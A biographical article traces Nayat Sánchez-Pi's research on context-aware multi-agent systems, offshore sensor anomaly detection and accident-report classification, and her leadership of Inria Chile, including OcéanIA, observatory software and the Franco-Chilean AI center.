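# Nayat Sánchez-Pi: from computer science research to leading Inria Chile

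## Who is Nayat Sánchez-Pi, and what did she research in Madrid?

Nayat Sánchez-Pi is a Cuban-born computer scientist who has directed Inria Chile since September 2018. Inria Chile is the Santiago research and innovation centre of Inria, France's national public research institute for digital science and technology. It was set up in 2012 to promote scientific and industrial exchange between France and Chile. She is also chief executive of the Inria Chile Foundation, the Chilean legal body behind the centre. She studied in Havana and Madrid, and her early research dealt with software that adapts what it offers people to who and where they are.

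The dates below come from two Inria Chile pages, both titled *Nayat Sanchez-Pi*. One is her current official profile, and the centre published the other when she took over in 2018.

| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2007 | Degree in computer science | University of Havana |
| 2005 or 2006 to 2012 | Teaching post | Universidad Carlos III de Madrid |
| 2007 | Master's degree | Universidad Carlos III de Madrid |
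| 2009 | Visiting researcher | University of Lisbon |
| 2010 | Visiting researcher | University College Dublin |
| 2011 | Doctorate | Universidad Carlos III de Madrid |
| 2011 to 2012 | Postdoctoral researcher | Universidade Federal Fluminense, Brazil |
| 2012 to 2015 | Scientific director | Instituto de Lógica, Filosofia e Teoria da Ciência, Rio de Janeiro |
| 2015 to 2019 | Associate professor | Rio de Janeiro State University |
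| 2018 | Senior researcher | Inria Saclay, France |
| Since 1 September 2018 | Director | Inria Chile, Santiago |

Some of these dates are hard to reconcile. Her current profile lists her as a professor in Madrid from 2005, two years before her master's degree and six before her doctorate. It has her in that job until 2012, but also lists a postdoctoral post in Brazil in 2011. Her earlier profile lists her as an assistant professor from 2006, which narrows the gap between the job and her degrees slightly, and extends the Brazilian post into 2012, so the two posts still overlap.

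The most likely explanation for the first is language. In Spanish a *profesor* is anyone who teaches at a university, and Spanish universities gave junior teaching posts to people still working on their doctorates. In *Curriculum Vitae*, Molina López, one of her supervisors, lists four years in such a post, as an *ayudante*, or assistant, at the same university before he took his doctorate in 1997. The overlap with Brazil is harder to explain. She defended her thesis on 30 September 2011, so strictly postdoctoral work could have filled only the last three months of that year, and her Madrid post would have run alongside it into 2012.

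Whatever her title, she taught. Molina López names her as a lecturer on two summer courses in 2007, one on agents in ambient intelligence and one on services for mobile devices. She also coordinated free online course materials on business computing (2009–10) and on computing for the tourism industry (2010–11).

Some outside evidence also supports the visits abroad, and it fits their dates without proving them. Eleni Mangina of University College Dublin gave a seminar in Madrid in 2008–09 and then wrote a paper with Sánchez-Pi that came out in 2010, the year of the Dublin stay. Luis Correia of the University of Lisbon taught seminars in Madrid in two successive years and later sat on her thesis committee. Another visiting lecturer in 2008–09 came from the Universidade Federal Fluminense, where Sánchez-Pi went after her doctorate.

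### Ambient intelligence and the problem of the thesis

In Madrid she researched ambient intelligence, in which computing built into people's surroundings detects them and serves them without their having to operate anything that looks like a computer. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Mark Weiser, who in 1991 imagined computers vanishing into everyday objects. Such surroundings need context-aware software, which adapts what it offers to a user's situation, such as their location, role and device.

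In *Multi-agent System (MAS) Applications in Ambient Intelligence (AmI) Environments*, Sánchez-Pi, Mangina and colleagues (2010) adopted a broad definition of context from earlier work, as any information that helps to characterise a situation relevant to the exchange between a user and an application. They then classified context by how a system can obtain it. Users can enter details that rarely change, such as their name or nationality, but the system needs sensors to track their position, which changes by the minute. They also noted that most research had focused on the state of the environment, such as place and time, and less on the state of the user, such as mood.

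Her technical solution was nearly always a multi-agent system, which is a set of separate programs, or agents, that pursue their own goals and exchange messages. In a large public building, for example, a shop holds data on its stock, a traveller's phone holds the traveller's preferences, and the wireless network holds everyone's position. One central program could collect all of this, but it would create a bottleneck and put a great deal of personal data in one place. With agents, each party's program keeps its own data and shares only what a particular service requires.

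All this was well known by the late 2000s, but there was still no settled way to judge whether a context-aware system was any good. Sanchez Pi (2011) took up this problem in *Intelligent techniques for context-aware systems*. User trials, the usual way to test software, work poorly for these systems because putting sensors throughout a building is expensive, following people around raises privacy problems, and the surroundings change so constantly that two trials are rarely alike. She argued that an evaluation method has to take account of the type of scenario, because a measure that suits one setting may mean little in another.

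She first had to build a system that she could evaluate. Her thesis starts from a commercial platform with a context manager, the component that gathers and supplies information about users' situations. She represents that information formally in a knowledge-based system, argues that agents are a suitable technique, and proposes a generic agent architecture intended for many different applications. On top of this she adds a multimodal interface, which people can use in more than one way. She then presents the evaluation method, with experimental tests in ambient-intelligence scenarios.

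José Manuel Molina López and Javier Carbó Rubiera supervised her thesis and regularly co-wrote papers with her. Molina had also supervised the doctoral theses of Carbó, who wrote on reputation and negotiation among software agents, and Luis Martí, who defended six months before she did.

The thesis passed *cum laude* by unanimous vote, with a "European mention", a label for doctorates with an international element within Europe. It also won the Extraordinary Doctorate Award mentioned in her profiles. Universidad Carlos III de Madrid's *Premios Extraordinarios de Doctorado* confirms the award, listing her as one of three winners in computer science and technology for 2010/11. The thesis title in that list ends in "context aware systems adaptation". Universidad Carlos III de Madrid's *Departamento de Informatica* (2011) gives a similar title and lists Carbó as the only supervisor. The author,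 department and year match, so the titles surely refer to the same thesis.

### A passenger arrives at Barajas

The example she returned to most often was Madrid-Barajas airport. Sánchez-Pi, Carbó and Molina (2010), in *Analysis and Design of a Multi-Agent System Using Gaia Methodology*, designed a system there for the passengers, crew and ground staff of the airline Iberia. The group had already built a centralised version on commercial software that located devices over Wi-Fi. The new one spread the work over three types of agent:

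- The **central agent** registers users, keeps track of where they are and alerts nearby services.
- **Provider agents** act for services such as the check-in desk, and make the offers.
- A **client agent** runs on each user's mobile device and deals with the others for its owner.

Gaia, the method in the title, treats a system of agents as a human organisation. The designer first lists the roles, with the permissions and duties of each, and later decides which agent fills which. Sánchez-Pi and her co-authors defined eight roles, including ones for managing users, matching profiles to services and negotiating. They also set rules for the order of actions, which require the central agent to filter the providers before warning the ones that remain.

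They split the airport into customs, commercial, office, check-in and boarding-bridge zones, with a sixth zone that contains the other five. All the agents use a shared vocabulary, or ontology, to refer to places, people and services. The ontology also links each service to the roles that receive it. For example, pilots, flight technical officers and cabin crew get the weather map, while pilots and passengers get the safety information.

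Each user has a profile in two parts. The public part holds name, role, passport number, nationality and flight details. The private part is optional and can hold languages, profession, reason for travel, smoking habits and relationships with other passengers. The paper follows a passenger called Don:

1. Don walks into range of the airport's wireless network. The client agent on his device sends the central agent a registration request, along with his public profile.
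2. The central agent works out Don's position and computes which services are close to him.
3. It notifies the provider agents of those services that Don is there, and passes them his public profile.
4. The check-in provider now has his flight details. It can offer automated check-in, after asking whether he has any baggage, or send him to the right desk with the expected delay and the length of the queue.
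5. The client agent and the provider negotiate over the offer. The client agent also filters whatever arrives against Don's private profile, so that he sees only what is likely to interest him.

The last step is clever because the system sends offers to the device and keeps the person's tastes there. Most recommendation systems send those tastes to a server, which decides what to show. The privacy protection here has an odd gap, though, because the passport number is in the public half of the profile and is sent in the first message.

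In the experiment, the agents ran on real software, and the client agent ran on a real handset, an HTC Touch with a 200 MHz processor. The location sensors were simulated, with the central agent generating the movements of Don, an imaginary passenger. The test, described as validation, showed only that messages flowed in the right order for this one passenger. It involved no actual travellers and did not measure speed or accuracy. Reputation scores for agents and services were planned but not yet included.

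In the paper with Mangina, Sánchez-Pi and her colleagues reworked the design. A positioning agent and a facilitator agent took over the central agent's work, and the traveller's agent now made the first contact. Don's agent had waited for nearby services to approach it. In the new version, the agent of a passenger named Paul receives his position, sends it to the facilitator with a request for automated check-in, and gets back the identity of the agent that provides it. They added a second case, a spoken information service for Madrid's Atocha railway station, where the system could use a traveller's habits, such as a preferred time of day or type of train, to shorten the conversation. They again simulated the sensors, and left a quantitative comparison with the old design and a trial in real surroundings for later.

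Besides airports and stations, Sánchez-Pi worked on several other settings. Universidad Carlos III de Madrid's *Departamento de Informatica* (2009) lists papers by her from that year alone on intelligent homes for older people, commerce through mobile devices and web services that people can use by voice. The range is wide, as one would expect from someone seeking a general architecture. It also made the lack of a standard measure more of a problem, since she faced the question of evaluation again in each new setting.

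### Putting numbers on the airport

In *Agent-based Simulation with Netlogo to Evaluate AmI Scenarios*, Carbo, Sanchez-Pi and Molina (2024) gave the clearest numerical answer to whether passengers do better with ambient intelligence than without it. The study came years after Sánchez-Pi's thesis, when she was already working in Rio de Janeiro. The 2024 date is for an online version. The university's research portal dates the journal article, *Agent-based simulation with NetLogo to evaluate ambient intelligence scenarios* (2018), to January 2018.

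The group's existing agents used too much computing power to run in large numbers, so the researchers rebuilt the airport in NetLogo, a programming environment for simulating crowds of simple agents. Departing passengers go through check-in, passport control, shops and boarding gates. Arriving passengers collect their baggage, may shop, and leave through passport control. Walking one square takes one step of simulated time, and queues form wherever a service is busy.

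Half the passengers in the model have ambient intelligence. Those without it must walk to the information panels to find their check-in counter, gate or baggage belt, and then wander from shop to shop until they find one that matches their interests. Those with it get the same information by message and walk straight to the right place. The messages take a little of their time and can also queue. Service times vary at random with each passenger's profile. Passengers with more suitcases take longer at check-in, and passport control takes longer for those with a higher "danger perception", a value the model ties to physical appearance and nationality.

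Carbo and colleagues used two measures. The first, satisfaction, adds a large positive value for catching the flight and a small one for enjoyable shopping, and subtracts a small amount for time spent in queues. The second is the average time a passenger spends in the airport. These are the averages over 30 runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Measure | Without ambient intelligence | With ambient intelligence |
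|---|---|---|
| Total satisfaction | −21,858.51 (1,415.67) | −13,596.34 (1,937.87) |
| Average time in the airport | 145.31 (7.26) | 122.87 (4.93) |

The paper reports a time saving of about 18% and an improvement in satisfaction of about 40%. The gap of 22.44 steps is 18% of the shorter time, but about 15% of the time taken by passengers without the system, which is the natural baseline. Both satisfaction totals are negative, so passengers with ambient intelligence are still dissatisfied overall, but roughly 38% less so. That percentage also depends on the points chosen for a caught flight or a minute in a queue.

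The difference between the groups is still large compared with the variation between runs. The two satisfaction curves are nearly the same at the start of a run, then separate as queues lengthen and passengers begin to miss flights. In this model, directions on a phone help a good deal when the airport is crowded but little when it is quiet.

But the model's design partly determines its result. Passengers with ambient intelligence are programmed to skip the detours, so the simulation can measure only the benefit of skipping them. It cannot test whether Wi-Fi would locate people accurately, whether the agents would recommend the right shop, or whether travellers would follow the advice. The two groups also stand in the same queues, so some of the advantage may come from reaching the counter before other passengers, and that part would shrink if everyone had the system. The paper tests only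 an even split between the groups and leaves other proportions, along with maps of real airports, to future work. It also acknowledges that the passengers' data were randomly generated and that NetLogo's simplicity left the agents very few choices to reason about.

The original design included an evaluator agent, which stores users' opinions of each service to improve their next visit. The simulation does not use this agent because its passengers never return.

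## What did she do in Brazil, and who is Luis Martí?

After testing her systems in Madrid on simulated sensors and imaginary passengers, Sánchez-Pi moved to Brazil in 2011 and worked with readings from real machines on offshore oil platforms.

She started as a postdoctoral researcher at the Universidade Federal Fluminense (UFF) in Niterói, across the bay from Rio de Janeiro. Her entry in BrCris, a Brazilian register of researchers, lists UFF's Active Documentation and Intelligent Design Laboratory (ADDLabs) among the groups she worked with. Ana Cristina Bicharra Garcia of ADDLabs became her regular co-author on papers about the oil industry.

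From 2012 to 2015 she worked for the Instituto de Lógica, Filosofia e Teoria da Ciência (ILTC), the Institute of Logic, Philosophy and Theory of Science. In its current profile of her, Inria Chile says she was ILTC's scientific director, in charge of major projects in artificial intelligence, human-computer interaction and the internet of things at Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. In its 2018 profile, Inria Chile instead described her as a senior researcher at ILTC who acted as chief science officer at ADDLabs. These are probably the same job, with ILTC employing her and much of the work done at the university laboratory. Her papers from those years list ILTC's address in Niterói, where the laboratory is also based.

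In 2015 she became an associate professor at Rio de Janeiro State University, where she taught artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction in the department of informatics and computer science. According to a United Nations biography, she also co-founded and co-led the RIO Group, which researched artificial intelligence and optimisation. The state's research funding agency, FAPERJ, named her a Young Scientist of the State of Rio de Janeiro.

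The papers on her oil work mention a major Brazilian petroleum conglomerate with more than 70 platforms. It is almost certainly Petrobras, though the papers never name it.

### Faults in offshore machines

Turbomachines, such as turbines, compressors and fans, have a spinning rotor that adds energy to a moving fluid or takes energy out of it. An oil platform has between six and 20 of them, each with 150 to 300 sensors that send a reading every five seconds. The platform's automatic controls react when a reading leaves a fixed range, usually set by the manufacturer, but by then the problem may be well under way.

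In *Anomaly Detection Based on Sensor Data in Petroleum Industry Applications*, Martí, Sanchez-Pi and colleagues (2015) tried to detect faults earlier. They lacked labelled examples of failures for a program to learn from. Operators also ran the machines at different intensities without logging the changes, so a sudden jump in a reading could mean either a fault or a change in intensity. There was also a lot of data. The company's estimate of 43.2 million readings a day fits a single platform with about 2,500 sensors, and all its platforms together produced over a trillion readings a year.

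To tell faults from changes of throttle, they used time-series segmentation, which cuts a long record into stretches where the machine behaves in a uniform way. Their algorithm works on one sensor at a time:

1. It fits a straight line to the sensor's record.
2. It runs a statistical test of whether a line describes the data well enough. If so, it keeps the record as one segment.
3. If not, it finds the moment when the line is furthest from the data and cuts the record there, unless the cut would leave too short a piece.
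4. It repeats the process on each piece, up to a set number of rounds.

They named it YASA, for "yet another segmentation algorithm". The user mainly has to choose how strict the test in step 2 should be. Most other methods need the number of segments, or something like it, in advance, and Martí and colleagues pointed out that anyone who knows that number has already nearly solved the problem.

The segments then go to a one-class classifier. An ordinary classifier learns from examples of every category, here healthy and faulty readings. A one-class classifier learns from healthy readings only, draws a boundary around them and treats anything outside it as an anomaly. The type they used, a one-class support vector machine (SVM), dates from 1999. It measures how similar a new reading x is to a training reading xᵢ with the function

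K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

This equals 1 when the two are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed that depends on σ. The SVM multiplies each similarity by a weight αᵢ, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is below a threshold ρ:

Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) < ρ

Training sets the weights and the threshold. It lets a chosen fraction of the training readings fall outside the boundary, so a few bad readings among the healthy ones have little effect. Martí and colleagues tuned the remaining settings with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, discards the poor ones and varies the rest.

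They first tested the segmentation on its own, using readings taken every five minutes in the first half of 2012 from more than 250 sensors on one turbomachine. They compared YASA with four established algorithms. Its errors were statistically indistinguishable from those of three of them, but it generally needed less computing time, which matters a lot at a trillion readings a year.

For the main experiment they took 64 sensors on a turbomachine over the same six months. They compared YASA plus the one-class SVM with the SVM alone and with the platform operator's existing method. In the operator's method, an expert picks a stretch of good data, the software works out a normal range from it, and readings that stay outside the range count as a possible failure. The test set had 20 anomalies from each sensor, 1,280 in all, along with normal cases. The paper shows the accuracy scores only as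 charts, but it does list which differences were statistically significant:

| Type of sensor record | YASA + SVM against SVM alone | YASA + SVM against operator's method | SVM alone against operator's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | No clear difference | Better | Worse |
| Changing between operating regimes | Better | Better | No clear difference |
| Noisy | Better | Better | No clear difference |
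| All records | Better | Better | Better |

This is roughly what one would expect if segmentation works. It helps when a machine changes regime and makes little difference when the record is steady, because there is little to segment.

The results for steady records are inconsistent, though. The combined method beat the operator's method, which beat the SVM alone, but the combined method did not clearly beat the SVM alone. The researchers used McNemar's test, which counts the cases that only one of two methods gets right. If all three methods were tested on the same cases, the combined method's lead over the SVM alone is the sum of the other two leads, so it should also have been significant. Perhaps one of the results is a misprint, or the comparisons used different cases.

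A bigger gap is the rate of false alarms in normal use. Anomalies were common in the test set but are presumably rare on a working platform. The method checks each sensor's readings an hour at a time, so a platform with 2,500 sensors would need 60,000 checks a day. If one check in a hundred gave a false alarm, the crew would get 600 a day. The experiment was also small. Its 64 sensors produced about 3.4 million readings in six months, less than one platform produces in two hours. Tuning the settings for accuracy requires some known anomalies, and it is unclear from the paper whether these were separate from the test cases.

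The researchers wanted a single alarm for each machine that combined the results from all its sensors, weighted by each sensor's importance, but they tested only the results for individual sensors. They left for later the case where several sensors' readings are each slightly off and only the combination is worrying. They also wrote about predicting failures, but did not report how long before a failure the warning would come.

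An earlier paper on the main experiment, *Combining Support Vector Machines and Segmentation Algorithms for Efficient Anomaly Detection* (Martí, Sanchez-Pi and colleagues, 2014), reports that the company had already deployed a system built around the method. That is good evidence that the software was practical, but neither paper reports how many faults it caught.

### Sorting accident reports

The same group also worked on accidents to people. Accident investigations in the oil industry produce masses of text, and *Information Extraction Techniques for Health, Safety and Environment Applications in Oil Industry* (2013) notes that experts and auditors interpret the same material differently. A safety manager who wants every accident of a certain kind has to search free text, where a query can return thousands of summaries. In *Text Classification Techniques in Oil Industry Applications* (2014),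 Sanchez-Pi, Martí and Garcia expected a structured database to return a few hundred well-formed results instead. They gave these numbers as an illustration and had not measured them.

To build such a database, software has to read each report and identify what went wrong. The usual approach was to train a classifier on a large set of reports that people had already sorted. Sánchez-Pi and her colleagues instead used an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the kind she had built for the airport in Madrid. Their method analyses the text, recognises the health or safety control that failed, and then classifies the failure.

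Suppose a report says that a worker fell from scaffolding while wearing an unclipped harness. An ontology might list a harness as protective equipment and a fall as a type of accident, and the software could use those entries to file the report under failures of protective equipment. The software would also need synonyms, because people describe the same thing in different words. The 2014 paper cites Lucene, an open-source search library, and a Brazilian Portuguese synonym dictionary, which suggests that the researchers used existing tools to match terms.

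The same three authors extended the method in *Improving ontology-based text classification* (2016). The new version emphasizes technical terms and weighs how relevant they are to the text. In the abstract, they claim better accuracy than traditional classifiers but give no figure, so it is hard to judge the size of the improvement.

They acknowledged that the new version depends more heavily on its subject. A vocabulary for offshore oil would be little use in a hospital, and someone has to update it as equipment changes. Any classifier is also limited to sorting what the investigator wrote. If the investigator blames a careless worker and leaves out the broken guard rail, the database will record the accident the same way.

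Both studies date from just before deep learning took over this kind of work. The researchers chose the vocabulary, the similarity function and the statistical test by hand, partly because they had so few labelled examples. Today a company would more likely give its accident reports to a language model, which doesn't need a hand-built ontology or a large set of sorted reports.

Sánchez-Pi also worked on preventing accidents, in research that clearly resembles her work in Madrid. *Ontology Definition and Cognitive Analysis in Ocupational Health and Security (OHS) Environments* proposes a system that combines data from several sources to assess the risk to a particular employee at a given place and moment. Her airport software had assessed a passenger's situation in much the same way to offer the right service. Sanchez-Pi, Martí and colleagues (2014) addressed the same problem in *High-level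 Information Fusion for Risk and Accidents Prevention in Pervasive Oil Industry*, and Molina, her former supervisor in Madrid, was again a co-author.

### Luis Martí

Luis Martí, the lead author of the turbomachine papers, had followed a path very similar to hers. BrCris' *Luis Martí Orosa* lists a computer science degree from the University of Havana, a doctorate from Universidad Carlos III de Madrid and teaching posts at both. He was then a postdoctoral fellow at the Technical University of Dortmund in Germany.

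In Brazil, Martí first held a Young Talent of Science fellowship at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro. CNPq, the national research council, funded the fellowship and part of the turbomachine work. He later became an adjunct professor at UFF, where Garcia worked. By the time of a follow-up study by Martí, Sanchez-Pi and colleagues (2017), *On the combination of support vector machines and segmentation algorithms for anomaly detection*, Martí and Garcia were both at UFF's Institute of Computing, and Sánchez-Pi was at the state university.

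There is less evidence for his later career. The Org's *L. M*, an undated entry in a business directory, gives only initials, but the degrees and earlier posts it lists match Martí's. It dates his UFF professorship to 2015–2019 and lists a senior research post at Inria, a period as chief science officer of the company Docugami, and a current position as *directeur de recherche* at Inria Chile. In French research institutes, that title normally means a senior researcher, who does not necessarily manage anyone.

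His speciality is multi-objective optimisation, the search for good solutions when goals conflict. For example, a design change that makes a pump cheaper to run may also make it less reliable. Such problems usually have a set of best trade-offs rather than a single best solution. In this set, known as the Pareto set, no goal can be improved without making another worse. Evolutionary algorithms suit these problems because they work with many candidate solutions at once. The algorithm that tuned the turbomachine detector came from his doctoral thesis on the subject.

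Sánchez-Pi also worked with him in this field. Rankless' *Luis Martí*, a list of his publications, includes a 2017 paper the two wrote with Eduardo Segredo and Emma Hart on how the rule for choosing surviving candidates affects the diversity of the trade-offs found. Diversity matters because a set of nearly identical solutions gives the person deciding no real choice.

They were still working together on anomaly detection in 2021, when she was running Inria Chile. With the astronomer Paula Sánchez-Sáez and others, they used deep learning to search large data sets for active galactic nuclei (the bright centres of some galaxies) whose brightness varied in unusual ways. As in their work on the oil platforms, they had to pick out the few records that differed from the rest.

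## How did she come to lead Inria Chile, and what has it done under her?

Sánchez-Pi joined Inria in 2018 as a senior researcher while still an associate professor in Rio de Janeiro. She worked in TAU, a machine-learning group at Inria's Saclay centre near Paris. One of its members, Marc Schoenauer, specializes in the evolutionary algorithms that she and Luis Martí had used in Brazil.

Sánchez-Pi had been at Saclay for at most eight months when Inria's chief executive made her director of Inria Chile, from 1 September 2018. The board of the Inria Chile Foundation appointed her its chief executive the same year. Neither of her official profiles gives Inria's reason for choosing her, but her years of applied work for an oil company suited a centre whose purpose was to transfer research to Chilean industry.

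Sánchez-Pi still runs Inria Chile. Its report on a French diplomatic visit in May 2026 names her as director of both the centre and the Franco-Chilean Binational Center on Artificial Intelligence (Inria Chile, 2026). Her current profile also lists the Foundation post and two elected terms since 2021 on the board of ACTI, the association of Chilean information technology companies.

### The centre she took over

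Inria Chile is one of the centres that the Chilean government paid foreign research institutes to open in the country. The government was responding to an Inter-American Development Bank report that Chile was bad at turning research into technology that companies could use. Most public information about the centre's early years comes from its anniversary book, *Inria, una década en Chile* (2022), which Sánchez-Pi directed. In it, the mathematician Rafael Correa recalls travelling to France several times to persuade Inria to come. He thinks the offer of money mattered less than the strength of Chile's universities and the supply of talented students, whom French laboratories were short of.

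Nine Chilean universities backed the proposal, and in 2012 Inria opened the centre, still its only one outside France. Corfo, Chile's economic development agency, was the main Chilean funder until 2021, when ANID, the national research agency, took over. Sánchez-Pi was then three years into her directorship. The centre's mission is to do research in digital science and put the results to use. Earlier officers included José Miguel Piquer, its scientific director, and Cecilia Testart, who ran operations. Claude Puech chaired the Foundation's board at the time of the book.

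The book reports more than 190 projects, 650 collaborating researchers and 91 supported startups over the decade. These are the centre's own totals, and Sánchez-Pi was in charge for only the last four years, so they are a poor guide to what she added. Some programmes clearly predate her, such as student placements in France and the first spin-off company, EVoting, which runs electronic votes. Others started under her, including Inria Academy, a set of courses on Inria's open-source software that began in Chile in July 2019 and had trained more than 600 people by 2022.

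Piquer's contribution is less celebratory than the rest. He wrote that people in Chile now understood research and development, but that the country was still far from where it should be and perhaps needed to start again.

### OcéanIA

The largest scientific project of her directorship is OcéanIA, which studies how ocean life and a changing climate affect each other. Much of it is about plankton, the drifting organisms that feed most marine life and take up carbon dioxide. According to Inria Chile's *OcéanIA*, the project was to run from November 2020 to October 2024 on a budget of €1.5 million from Inria.

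The data came largely from the Tara Ocean Foundation, which operates a research schooner. The schooner left France in December 2020 and sampled plankton along the Chilean coast from February. AIhub's *Understanding the oceans and climate change* (2021) reported that it had finished by late May. The Paris Peace Forum, which runs an annual conference on international cooperation, lists the other partners, including the Universidad de Chile's mathematical modelling centre, the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, the Université de Nantes and the oceanography laboratory at Villefranche.

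A ship can sample only one place at a time, so researchers have very few measurements for the volume of water they want to describe. One of the project's answers was the physics-informed neural network, which learns from measurements and from the laws of physics together. It works like this for a wave:

1. The network takes a position x and a time t and outputs a guess u(x, t) at the height of the water.
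2. Wherever there is a measurement, the program squares the difference between guess and measurement. The average is the data error, D.
3. The guess should also obey the wave equation, ∂²u/∂t² = c² ∂²u/∂x², where c is the speed of the wave. The program checks this at many points, including ones nobody has measured. The average squared violation is the physics error, P.
4. Training adjusts the network to make wD + (1 − w)P as small as possible, where w is a weight between 0 and 1.

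The trouble is that nobody knows the right w in advance. If it is too high, the network copies the noise in the measurements and behaves badly between them. If it is too low, the network can settle on a wave that obeys the equation perfectly and never happened. (A flat sea obeys it too.)

Sánchez-Pi worked on this with Taco de Wolff, Hugo Carrillo and Martí, beginning with *Towards Optimally Weighted Physics-Informed Neural Networks in Ocean Modelling* (2021). In later papers they treated the two errors as conflicting goals and used multi-objective optimisation, Martí's speciality, to find the best trade-offs between them instead of guessing the weight. A 2022 version also searched for the number of layers, the number of neurons in each and the function each neuron computes. It found accurate solutions for the wave equation and for Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow. Both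 are standard textbook tests, though, and much simpler than a real ocean with coastlines, salt and weather.

The publications listed on OcéanIA's website, Inria's *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling for Understanding Oceans and Climate Change*, cover more than the project's name suggests, including robotic sailboats, deforestation in satellite images and frost on land. To predict frost, Hernan Lira, Martí and Sánchez-Pi (2022) combined readings from an experimental site with those of 10 nearby weather stations. They used a graph neural network, which treats each station as a point in a network and learns how much weight to give each neighbour and each past reading. It predicted minimum temperatures 6, 12, 24 and 48 hours ahead, and did better than the simpler statistical and machine-learning methods they compared it with. The study resembles her work in Madrid and on the oil platforms,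 where she also had to interpret data from many sensors at once.

The best-known journal on the list is *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where José Ignacio Arroyo and four colleagues published a general formula in 2022 for how biological rates change with temperature. They tested it on organisms from viruses to mammals and identified a general optimum at around 25°C. One of the five, Pablo Marquet, is an OcéanIA partner, but none of them worked at Inria Chile.

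The list is also the best evidence of her own contribution. She is a co-author of two of the five journal articles and 11 of the 14 conference papers. She is first author of only one of these, the 2020 paper that proposed the project, and also of the book-length research plan that followed in 2021. In computer science the first author has usually done most of the work, and a senior colleague who set the direction tends to come last. So she probably designed the project, raised the money and supervised, while younger researchers at the centre ran most of the experiments.

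The work on plankton genes, which is closest to the original question, seems to be the least finished. Inria Chile's *The role of Inria and academia-industry collaboration* (2025) describes two posters that the centre showed at Khipu, a Latin American AI meeting, but neither description includes a discovery about the ocean. Luis Valenzuela, a postdoctoral researcher, used explainable models to relate the genes in seawater samples to conditions such as temperature. He also pointed to language models trained on genetic sequences, with 600 million to 40 billion parameters, as a way to identify unknown proteins in the Tara data. José Vasquez-Bastías, a student intern, used ordinary language models to interpret formulas that another program had fitted to genomic data.

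The organisers of the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 and the Paris Peace Forum nevertheless chose OcéanIA as one of 50 projects from more than 770 applications, according to Inria Chile's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025). They were looking for AI that serves the public interest, a different test from scientific peer review. France's role as host and Chile's place on the summit's organising committee may also have helped.

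The second success is harder to explain by diplomacy. On 13 October 2026 Inria Chile announced a US$2.5 million award from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, which is more than OcéanIA's entire original budget. The money is for a planned digital twin of the ocean, a computer model that is updated with new measurements so that it keeps matching the real ocean. Google.org's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with the power of AI* confirms the award but not the amount. It describes an open model that will combine physical, chemical and biological data now held in separate collections. The 17 recipients share US$36 million, an average of about US$2.1 million, and Inria Chile is the only one in Latin America. They can also get six months of free help from Google's staff.

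### Software for observatories

Chile's northern deserts have some of the clearest skies in the world, and the centre has written software for observatories since its early days. The main example under Sánchez-Pi is L.O.V.E., the control-room display for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, which photographs the whole visible southern sky every few nights. The Association of Universities for Research in Astronomy (AURA), which oversees the observatory, commissioned the display. It lets operators follow more than 4,400 parameters a second in near real time, according to Inria Chile (2026).

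About ten people, including specialists in human-computer interaction from Inria Saclay, built the system, starting in 2019. Inria Chile's *Successful transfer* (August 2026) describes its handover at the end of 2024, when the observatory received the source code, ready-to-run software packages and manuals so that its own staff could maintain the system. The observatory began its ten-year survey on 29 June 2026, as the French physics laboratory LAPP reported in *Action! The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins the Largest Cosmic Film Ever Made* (2026). Inria Chile claims that the display reduces the risk of human error but offers no measurements. Sánchez-Pi inherited the collaboration with AURA, which began in 2017, a year before she arrived, and oversaw the system's development and handover.

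The centre has also signed a memorandum of understanding with the European Southern Observatory to cooperate on using AI to maintain and operate the Very Large Telescope and the Extremely Large Telescope. The agreement has not yet led to a finished product.

Her own role is clearer in a smaller astronomy project. With Paula Jofré of the Universidad Diego Portales, she supervised Theosamuele Signor's doctoral thesis, which applied physics-informed neural networks to the atmospheres of stars. He defended it on 11 May 2026, and the centre's announcement the next day was about the method's limits in modelling these atmospheres in three dimensions. The result is useful to the group, which had put a lot of work into these networks.

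### The Binational Center

In November 2024, Inria and Chile's science ministry agreed to create the Franco-Chilean Binational Center on Artificial Intelligence, at a ceremony with presidents Gabriel Boric and Emmanuel Macron. Inria Chile's announcement (2024) lists six areas of work, from AI evaluation to support for public policy, and names Inria Chile as the operator. Sánchez-Pi became the Center's director. The Center looks more like a programme than a separate laboratory. Neither the announcement nor the page on the launch mentions a budget.

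At the launch in Paris on 10 February 2025 she announced five priorities for the year. The first was a project on AI evaluation and security with INESIA, the French national institute for that subject. It was to develop methods, benchmarks and tools for checking that AI systems are reliable, robust, secure and transparent. The centre's news since then suggests mixed progress:

| Priority for 2025 | What the centre had announced by mid-October 2026 |
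|---|---|
| AI evaluation and security project with INESIA | Work on testing language models' cultural knowledge, but no project with INESIA |
| Generative AI for languages with little digital text | A Mapudungun–Spanish translation project, presented in November 2024, before the launch |
| Shared computing infrastructure | A place in the consortia behind two planned Chilean supercomputing centres |
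| More research internships in both countries | Nine Chilean students chosen for France in 2026, against 11 in late 2024; four French students in Santiago in 2026 |
| First Franco-Chilean AI summit, in Chile | No such event |

The summit almost certainly did not take place in 2025. It was meant to bring France's nine AI clusters to Chile, and the centre would be unlikely to leave an event of that size out of its news. The summit does not appear in Inria Chile's list of cooperation news from May 2025 to June 2026, or in the general headlines up to October 2026. The centre did gather French and Chilean AI organisations in June 2025 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, and it returned to the fair a year later.

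The INESIA project is harder to judge because technical work can go on for a long time before anyone announces it. But it was the priority most directly about AI safety, and it has produced no public result 20 months after the launch.

The Center has been steadier at funding joint research. It now issues the Chilean calls for Inria's Associate Teams, three-year partnerships between an Inria group and one abroad. Inria Chile (2026) announced two new ones that will run until 2028:

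- **RAISGATE** studies games in which a defender has to commit to a plan before one or more attackers respond, while conditions change at random. The researchers want to apply the theory to preventing wildfires and to protecting machine-learning systems from people who feed them false data.
- **MULTIMEDIAT** aims to build conversational agents that mediate political debates, using speech, faces and gestures as well as the arguments themselves.

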